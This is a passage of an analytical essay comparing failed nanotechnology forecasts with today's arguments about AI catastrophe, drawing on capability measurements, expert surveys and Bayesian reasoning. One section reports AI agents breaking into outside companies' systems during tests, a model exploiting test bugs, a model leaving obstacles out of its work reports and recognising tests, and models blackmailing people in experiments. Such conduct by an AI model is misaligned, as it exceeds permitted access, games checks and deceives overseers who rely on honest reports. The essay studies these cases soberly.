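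Some of that gap arises because METR times programmers who are new to the problem, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, the tests would overstate the horizon about threefold instead of 33-fold. A threefold overstatement equals less than a year's progress at the recent rate, though Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

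OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a less gloomy account. It estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, with agents managing 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. People still do much of the work, and outsiders can't verify the figures. Even so, nanotechnologists never had a record of success rates on real jobs doubling in seven months.

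### AI that helps to build AI

In 2000 Yudkowsky's self-improving seed AI was an idea on a mailing list. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how far AI is already speeding up its own development at one company. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one.)

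Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to mark and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending on research explains much of it.

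A twofold speed-up is also far short of the runaway process that Yudkowsky described to Hanson in 2008. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the speed-up could level off at twofold. METR saw no sign of anything that would stop progress within a year, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

### Recent forecasts and how they did

The assembler forecasts all erred in the same direction, since every date came too early. Recent forecasts of AI have erred in both.

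The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI). In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. When the project later graded the scenario, it found the opposite error, with events moving more slowly than the scenario had described.

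By August 2025, readers had noticed that progress was behind the scenario's predictions. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results, and another reader pointed out that the scenario's graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. A third reader added that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs had risen from about 64% to 75%, roughly half the rise to 85% that the scenario predicted.

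The sceptics in the thread were right about 2025. But by Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview could do four-hour tasks with 80% reliability early in 2026, a few months late. After METR's study of Anthropic appeared, Zvi calculated in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a twofold speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who also worries about AI takeover, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But Naam puts the scenario's task lengths at more than 100 times what AI can do in real work inside companies.

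These forecasts missed by months rather than decades, but they covered only a year or two. A delay of a few months is proportionally large for a forecast made nine months ahead. Nobody yet knows how accurate the same people will be over twenty years, the range over which Drexler failed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gives sceptics some support. Even assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert does not expect it until about 2050. Someone who expects AGI much sooner can reply that these experts have underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise. But an expert who thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities could make that mistake and still be right about 2050.

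People also draw different conclusions from the new evidence. Giulio Prisco's *A conversation with Max More* is a discussion between two members of the old Extropians list. Prisco used to find the dates predicted on the list unrealistically optimistic, but today's AI has made him much more hopeful. Max More has become more cautious, and doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing any time soon.

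### Misbehaviour in tests

AI researchers have had several small accidents to study, whereas the nanotechnologists who feared arsenals of tiny machines had none. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined in, apparently mostly to find out how the test was scored. That same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

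These incidents show that capable agents can pursue a task by means their makers never allowed, and can escape an environment their makers thought was sealed. They don't show agents seeking power for its own sake. People had given these agents hacking tasks, though not against those targets, and then found out what had happened and stepped in.

Smaller faults are common. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the tests, and METR's estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on whether those runs counted as successes. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, behaved about as well as its predecessor on most tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, according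 to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

That last finding affects all the others, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model can tell the test from real use. This doesn't prove that the model has hidden bad intentions. It might behave identically in both settings, but testers would find that harder to confirm.

### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

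Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think people who argue that AI will cause catastrophe have avoided evidence altogether. The three founded Mechanize to automate work, and they open by saying their critics expect this to destroy the world. They have an interest in the answer, but their argument deserves a reply on its merits.

Barnett and colleagues criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training can't reliably give a model the goals its makers want, because training resembles evolution, which produced people who like ice cream without anything in the process "intending" it. Barnett and colleagues argue that if this theory predicts nothing about present systems, it can never be shown to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a model's friendliness poor evidence of its goals,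 because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

The cookie comparison works only in part. People have long experience of colleagues, whose minds are much like their own. They have much less experience of language models, and should be especially careful with models that can recognise a test. This is a reason to distrust friendly behaviour, but not to expect murder. It should make people less sure of either conclusion, whereas Yudkowsky is very sure that AI would kill people.

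Yudkowsky and Soares list some real cases, such as models that blackmailed people in experiments or cheated at programming. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things too, so the cases are evidence against "alien" motives. One reader of their essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster if nobody else shared that person's wishes. The reply therefore weakens the theory that AI minds are alien but leaves most of the danger in place.

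Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive about trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will have only one try, because the first AI able to kill everyone must never attempt it. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they think AI systems will probably pass through a similar stage in which people can notice and repair faults. They add that OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched for problems and patched them.

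The Hugging Face break-in, which came eight months after their essay, fits both accounts. People noticed a serious fault and responded before anything irreversible happened, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the agents had already reached somebody else's computers, so the response depended on the agents doing limited harm there. Trial and error needs failures that people can see and survive, and the two sides disagree about whether people will always be able to do both.

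It is too strong to call the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone "unfalsifiable". It is a conditional forecast that nobody could safely test, but events could one day prove it wrong. Another reader fairly objected that logical arguments count, not just experiments, particularly for behaviour that might appear only in very capable systems. But *Nanosystems* was a careful logical argument too. A theory gains credibility when it makes predictions along the way that could turn out wrong, and Barnett and colleagues are right that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict language models or how easy it would be to make them act friendly.

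Both sides could do better by stating in advance what evidence would change their minds. If models cheated steadily less as they grew more capable, even when they could not tell that they were being watched, people who expect doom ought to lower their estimates of its probability. Optimists ought to say how serious an incident would have to be before they stopped relying on fixing problems after they occur, but Barnett and colleagues don't say this.

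### Where the data stop

The argument for catastrophe is a chain, and the evidence is much better at one end than at the other.

| Step in the argument | What people can now observe | What still rests on theory |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do long and difficult work | Time horizons, success rates on real tasks | Whether judgement will catch up with coding |
| AI speeds up its own development | About a twofold gain at one company | Whether the gain feeds on itself |
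| AI acts against its makers' wishes | Cheating, break-ins during tests | Whether such faults grow or shrink as ability rises |
| People can no longer correct it | Signs that models recognise tests | Whether AI could resist a determined effort to stop it |
| Nearly everyone dies | Nothing | The whole step |

People can easily mistake success at one step for evidence about another. In September, for example, METR (2026) evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. It did not assess the model's alignment, so even an alarming result would have concerned only the pace of development.

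Premise 3 is therefore wrong about the arrival of powerful AI. People can test AI systems, see where they fail, and find them improved four months later, which no one could do with an assembler. Sceptics can still argue that the improvement will stop short of anything transformative, but they need evidence about AI, because the record of the 1990s doesn't show where AI progress will level off. The premise is much closer to the truth for the last two steps. Those who expect extinction are reasoning about a machine that nobody has built, as Drexler was in 1993. The chemists who accepted his gears and bearings did not thereby accept his dates.

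## Experts, institutions and governments, then and now

Most people cannot check the arguments about AI for themselves, so they look at who accepts them. Two of the scientists who made modern AI possible now warn that it could kill everyone, and governments have begun to test new models for danger. But the nanotechnologists among the futurists of the 1990s had distinguished supporters too, so such backing is not a strong reason to treat today's forecasts separately.

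### Nanotechnology in Washington

On 26 June 1992, Eric Drexler explained molecular nanotechnology to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who soon became Bill Clinton's running mate. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Drexler came at his own expense. Gore already knew and liked the idea. He thought the basic breakthroughs had happened long ago, and his best evidence was a 1959 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman. When Gore asked how long the technology would take, Drexler hesitated and then said that 15 years (until 2007) "would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

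Drexler also had scientific supporters. Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. Even Richard Smalley, who later attacked the assembler by arguing that its fingers would be too fat and too sticky, called himself a fan in 1993. He gave Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University, where he wanted a nanotechnology building. At the time he hoped to make a pair of carbon "nanofingers" that could pick things up like chopsticks.

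Some of the early objections were weak. Kurt Mislow, a chemist at Princeton, dismissed the whole idea as hand-waving. Other critics argued that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle made it impossible to move single atoms, but IBM researchers had already done it in 1989. The critics were still right to doubt that assemblers were coming soon.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wider audience in April 2000 by warning in *Wired* that people might abuse nanotechnology. The same year, the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme that went on to spend billions of dollars. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the authorities now believed Drexler.

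### A budget for something else

Most laboratory researchers used "nanotechnology" to mean much nearer-term work. MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999) describes films a few atoms thick that were already improving hard disks, and a transistor that IBM had made from a single carbon nanotube. Few of the chemists and physicists doing this work expected an assembler. Mark Reed of Yale said that no experiment had verified any of Drexler's ideas. Don Eigler, whose team had moved the xenon atoms, said Drexler had had "no influence on what goes on in nanoscience".

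Government funding followed the views of laboratory scientists. In Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Drexler's allies complain that none of the two dozen talks at the initiative's 2003 conference dealt with molecular manufacturing, and that direct federal funding for it was "nil". They wanted such funding, but their account fits what the laboratory scientists had been saying.

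Drexler and Smalley argued in public that year. In an open letter, Drexler said that his proposals had never needed the impossible fingers. Smalley then accepted that a machine might do precise chemistry with something like an enzyme, but he thought it would have to work in water and could make little that living things don't already make. Foresight replied that chemists had shown in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and that some work on vapours with no liquid. Foresight had the stronger argument, but being right about enzymes did not bring an assembler much closer.

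Drexler's forecast included a prediction that funders would support the work. He had reasoned that several routes led to the assembler, that each step would bring its own rewards, and that the final prize would be too tempting to resist. Advocates can therefore blame the missed dates on the lack of money only by conceding that he was wrong about funders.

Officials had endorsed a word but not the prediction that made it famous. "AI safety" is just as broad a term, and can refer to faked videos, hacking or human extinction. The staff of an institute with the phrase in its name may do useful work and still think extinction is very unlikely.

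### From two students to state institutes

The Extropians had far less support than Drexler. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, Max More recalls that two graduate students started the Extropy Institute "with no money", before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) includes a chronology that shows how that changed. In 2006 Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started a yearly Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky's institute. In 2008 the president of the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future. Its members seem to have taken human-level AI for granted, but many doubted that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. A co-founder of Skype helped set up a centre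 on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter that year calling for safe and beneficial AI, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020).

Governments became involved later. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before their release. After a 2023 summit in Britain, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Bengio chairs. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Under one arrangement, companies let intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). In September 2026, President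 Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police".

The assembler was late partly because hardly anyone paid to build it. By contrast, several of the world's richest companies are competing to build AI more capable than people, and their spending makes such AI more likely to arrive.

### What researchers say in surveys

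AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 people answered. The fourth was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before any of the break-ins and self-improvement figures that now dominate the debate.

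The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey in which AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. One question asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

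The question behind the 10% figure combined extinction with outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% was for extinction. People often repeat the result carelessly. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all".

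The researchers' dates are even more sensitive to wording. They gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. The two questions aren't identical, but a 56-year gap suggests that many people were guessing. Answers about extinction varied much less with wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of such forecasts, adds that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so knowing how to build the systems may not make their probabilities accurate.

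With a 10% response rate, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If those who didn't reply were half as likely as those who did to put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be 0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 25.5%, or about 28%. The median would fall below 10%, but more than a quarter of the field would still give an alarming answer.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ* with evidence from the 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everybody else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people already strongly worried about AI. It also shows that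 the typical answer depended little on how much respondents had thought about the subject, which is less reassuring about the answer's quality. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

Other surveys give some idea of how much the answers depend on who is asked and what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai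 mare risc al AI* reports the results.

| Who answered | What they judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe by 2030 if business continues as usual | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
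| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of control before 2050 | From very low to 80%; some refused to guess |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Self-improving AI as a major risk within five years | 30.4% very plausible, 7.8% not plausible at all |

People interested in the subject chose to be in the Harvard audience, and its results reflect that. The 272 experts' answers seem the most alarming, but the experts could count a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. A bad hurricane can cost that much, so we can learn little about extinction from their answers.

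A researcher can also put a 10% chance on disaster and rarely think about it. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though AI Impacts points out that 4% of those invited replied. In AI Impacts' latest survey, far more respondents worried about false information than about AI with the wrong goals. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. Researchers take the danger seriously but have not joined the camp that wants to stop AI development.

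### Eminent people who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Of the three, Hinton and Bengio are alarmed about AI. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

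LeCun, the third laureate, thinks fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is a few owners controlling AI, because people will get nearly all their information through it. He also doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, rules written to prevent a takeover could do harm by helping the largest companies shut out everyone else.

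The psychologist Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun that language models are a poor route to general intelligence, but he asked the US Senate for strict rules in 2023 because he thinks unreliable systems are already dangerous. He doubts the forecast but wants some of the same laws as those who believe it, a position that is easy to miss when people sort experts into believers and sceptics.

Other sceptics focus on how an AI would kill people. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a deadly virus is like building with Lego without instructions. He said the parts, temperature and order all have to be right, and the attempt will most likely fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much smarter AI could trick a person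 into doing the work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Larsen explains how an AI might get access to a laboratory, but not how it would get the biology right. Xing's objection is weaker, though, against the kind of AI Larsen has in mind, which would be far better at biology than Xing is.

Experts are qualified to judge only part of the argument. Hinton knows as much as anybody about how neural networks learn, so his opinion on how soon they might surpass people carries a lot of weight. His claim that AI could design nasty viruses is outside his field and closer to Xing's. Nobody is an expert on how a superintelligent machine would treat people, because there has never been one to study.

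### Where the experts got the idea

If today's researchers took the idea of AI catastrophe from the Extropians' successors, their agreement would add little to the older community's word.

The idea that machines could take control from people is much older than the Extropians, whose list opened in 1991. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, listed early statements of this idea in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posting as lukeprog (2012). In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler warned that machines would come to rule people, and urged war to the death against them. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines, and said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. He later said that switching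 off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and then replace them with robots.

This history shows that a mailing list didn't invent the idea of AI risk. It doesn't show that many people reached the idea independently, because Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, and Vernor Vinge built on Good's work. Muehlhauser hoped such a history would help people judge how often others reach the idea on their own, but his timeline can't show this because it leaves out everyone who considered the danger and dismissed it. Distinguished early forecasters also got the timing wrong. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century.

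The older community shaped how people now discuss the danger. Pueyo, an ecologist who blames free markets more than faulty programming, traces today's framing to a 2001 paper by Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligence is either friendly or hostile depending on its goals. The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both Good's 1965 article and the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A review should cite earlier work, but a reader who treats Good, the survey and the report as three independent sources is counting some of the same evidence twice.

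Hinton and Bengio seem to have changed their minds about when machines will be smarter than people mainly because of progress in their own field, rather than because of the Extropians. Hinton said in 2023 that he had thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away until he saw what large language models could do. Bengio has said that he expected AI in "decades or centuries" and now thinks it might take a few years. Their reasons for expecting such machines to be dangerous are closer to those that Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already published, though Hinton and Bengio can judge those reasons better than most readers.

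The warnings from inside the companies are less independent. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Hubinger and Larsen used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, and Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years. Although they know the systems well, they were familiar with the argument before those systems existed.

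Even the estimates may not be independent. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in the same week that Hubinger's figure was in the news, so he may have been accepting someone else's estimate rather than making his own.

### Money and motives

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about doom because it makes their products sound powerful, or because strict rules would hurt smaller rivals. Either motive is plausible, but companies also have a motive to play the danger down, since fear could bring rules that delay their products. Coxon accuses them of doing this. He says executives choose sensible words for the press and admit their fear in private, though outsiders have only his word for it.

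Warnings are more likely to be sincere when the speaker gives something up to make them. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. But a sincere forecast can still be wrong, as Yudkowsky's was in 1999 when he expected nanotechnology by 2010.

People who reject the alarm have interests too. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away many of its models and stood to lose from limits on them. He has since founded a company that uses a different approach from language models. Foresight similarly accused Smalley of attacking assemblers because public fear of them threatened his research funding. He may well have worried about his funding, but whether an assembler could work depended on the chemistry.

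Grace says that the surveys' organisers have no reason to please their funders, partly because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. That is a fair answer to the charge that she bends her results, but donors who fear AI may still be paying for more questions about extinction than researchers would otherwise ask.

### Why governments pay attention

Belfield lists five conditions, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, under which a group of experts tends to persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts know the decision-makers; they have respected data and aims that suit existing institutions; they get involved early, while the matter still seems technical; and they are more credible and united than their opponents. Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre on existential risk, thought that AI researchers met all five in 2020. Experts can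 meet all of them and still be wrong. The chemists who won government funding over Drexler had better laboratories and contacts, and would have had those advantages even if his machine had been feasible.

Governments also respond to voters, so even a politician who privately thought the danger was nonsense would have reason to hold a hearing. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

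Acting on a risk doesn't require believing that it is likely. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sensibly pay for an institute to test models, just as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. The existence of such an institute therefore doesn't show whether officials think the chance is 1% or 50%. The institute's findings about the models are much better evidence about the danger, and they would be just as good if a university had paid for the tests.

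Official disbelief is no more informative. According to Ortutay and Sanders, Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, but a president could have that fear whether AI was harmless or deadly.

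## How far the failed forecasts should move an estimate of AI risk

A poor record is a reason to trust a forecaster less, but to use the base-rate argument we need to estimate how much less. We can treat a community's warning as evidence, then ask how strong that evidence would be if the community had a good record and how much its failed forecasts weaken it.

### A warning as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in odds. A probability of 2% is the same as odds of 1 to 49, since the claim would be true once for every 49 times it was false. In this form the rule is:

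posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a claim before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A warning has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. Suppose a community would sound the alarm about 80% of disastrous technologies and 20% of harmless ones. Its alarm is four times as likely if the danger is real, so the ratio is 4. If someone reviews its old forecasts and concludes that the figure for harmless technologies should be 53%, the ratio drops to 80/53, or about 1.5.

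A reader might think there is a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2070, then hear the community's warning. Later she sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 that is unrelated to the community, perhaps from tests of AI models. All these numbers are invented.

| What she has taken into account | Warning with ratio 4 | Warning with ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 2% |
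| The warning | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| The warning and the independent evidence | 29% | 13% |

The 29% comes from multiplying odds of 1 to 49 by 4 and then by 5, which gives odds of 20 to 49. This is valid only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first.

The poor record lowers the estimate by 16 percentage points in the last row and by 4.5 in the other, though it divides the odds by the same 2.67 (4 / 1.5) in both. The number of points that the failures of the 1990s should take off an estimate of AI risk therefore depends on what else a person believes.

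The calculation doesn't supply the 2% either. Freitas-Groff's starting estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which shows how little agreement there is about that figure.

### Why a poor record does not refute the claim

If the imaginary community would also sound the alarm about 80% of harmless technologies, its alarm would be equally likely whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the reader's estimate would stay at 2%. The record would remove all the support the warning gave without counting against the claim.

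*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* makes the same point with an example instead of numbers. Two respected archaeologists, both Mormons, each publish a paper. One claims that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally odd, but Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first, so the second deserves more attention. If many Mormons turned out to find the Zulu claim in their scripture too, a reader could lose interest in that paper as well. Her probability for the claim would then fall to what it was before she heard of the paper, but no lower.

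The essay is a reply to Yudkowsky, who had argued that believers in flying saucers, however embarrassing, are no evidence against aliens. The principle is sound, though he now benefits from it because critics hold his own early forecasts against him. Extropians longed for assemblers and endless life, so their belief was always weak evidence that either would arrive, but it didn't make either less likely.

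The ratio falls below 1 only if a forecaster does worse than chance. One commenter on the essay gives the example of a pathological liar, whose statements are a guide to what is false, but such people are rare. Even random answers to true-or-false questions are right half the time, as *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence* points out, and bad reasoning doesn't reliably lead to the opposite of the truth.

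Someone guessing at random which inventions will arrive by a given date would usually be right far less than half the time. Suppose that 5% of all proposed inventions arrive by the date, but 10% of those a certain enthusiast backs do. She is wrong nine times out of ten, but her backing still multiplies an invention's odds by about 2.1, from 1:19 to 1:9, so her opinion is worth having. A sceptic who wants to treat the Extropians as a reliable guide to what won't happen needs to know how often other people's proposed inventions arrived on time, which a list of the Extropians' failures doesn't show.

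A fruitless search is a better reason to go below the starting number. Another commenter on the essay argues that if motivated people have spent years looking for evidence and found very little, it probably doesn't exist. This argument fits assemblers fairly well, because their advocates have wanted them for four decades and nobody has built even a partial one. It fits AI less well. Safety researchers have had plenty of money and motive to look for misbehaving models. Finding only obedient ones would have counted against their fears, but they found models that cheated in tests and broke into other people's computers.

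A reader who throws out the community's warning altogether still has the 2% estimate she started with, and most people would not board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. Some people instead treat a worthless warning as reassurance. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of a version of this mistake, concluding "it'll be fine" from "We can't predict anything about it".

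### Confident misses and cautious ones

The more confident a forecaster was, the more trust she loses by being wrong. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor tells him not to take 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. He takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens with 250 mg and 500 mg, despite her warning each time. He decides she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had made no false forecast, because she had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

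The essay illustrates this numerically with the war in Ukraine. Two theories start at even odds. In the first, each new type of Western weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon, and in the second, the chance is zero. After three new weapons and no nuclear strike, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had put the chance at 98%, one new weapon without a nuclear strike would have lowered its probability to about 2%. At a 2% chance, it would take about 194 new weapons without a strike to lower it that far.

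The discount for the failed 1990s forecasts should therefore differ from forecaster to forecaster. Yudkowsky thought in 1999 that somebody was virtually certain to misuse nanotechnology, and he expected it by 2010. Drexler told Gore only that large-scale applications within 15 years "would not be surprising". Both were wrong about the timing, but Drexler had claimed much less. Most of the old dates came with no probability, so the discount also depends on how confident we assume the forecasters were. Treating every date as a 98% forecast makes the discount too large, while treating them all as 2% forecasts nearly eliminates it.

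The doctor's defence also works only where the danger grows and must eventually arrive. The essay contrasts her with "Penny Panic", who warns before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so the defence doesn't excuse her failed forecasts. Anyone she had partly persuaded should return to their earlier estimate, quickly if she had said 98% and slowly if she had said 2%.

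The essay puts AI in the same category as the drug because it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That is a good answer to people who think repeated caution about new models has discredited itself, but it doesn't settle the question of extinction. Even if AI is bound to become powerful, it doesn't follow that it will escape control, and whether it would kill everybody at some level of capability is still in dispute.

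### Ten failures or two

Sceptics often argue from a count of failed forecasts. The simplest way to turn a count into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every possible success rate seemed equally probable at the start. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten forecasts and no successes, the rule gives 1/12, or 8.3%.

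Laplace's rule treats the ten as separate trials. If all of them assumed that someone would soon build an assembler, then one mistaken assumption sank them together, and they carry less information than ten unrelated forecasts would. Their effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much. When every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ, a common formula is:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

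Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent forecasts. With no successes in two cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/4, three times the 1/12 it gives with no successes in ten.

Because the sample is small, the 25% depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption, which gives 50% with no cases at all, so it should not be read as credit to the forecasters. The prior that Freitas-Groff used for threatening inventions would give 4.5% after ten independent failures and 17% after two. Under either prior, ten linked failures give much less reason for doubting the forecasters than ten independent ones.

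Many of the failed forecasts were linked. The five dates in *Wired* were guesses about one machine, and all five were wrong because it has not been built. Uploading and the revival of frozen patients depended on the same machine. Kurzweil's forecast of rapidly lengthening lives is a more separate failure, as are the hopes for cheap space travel. Three independent failures seems a fair count, and Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance that the next forecast comes true. Someone who thinks a general taste for exciting futures caused all three could argue for counting only one.

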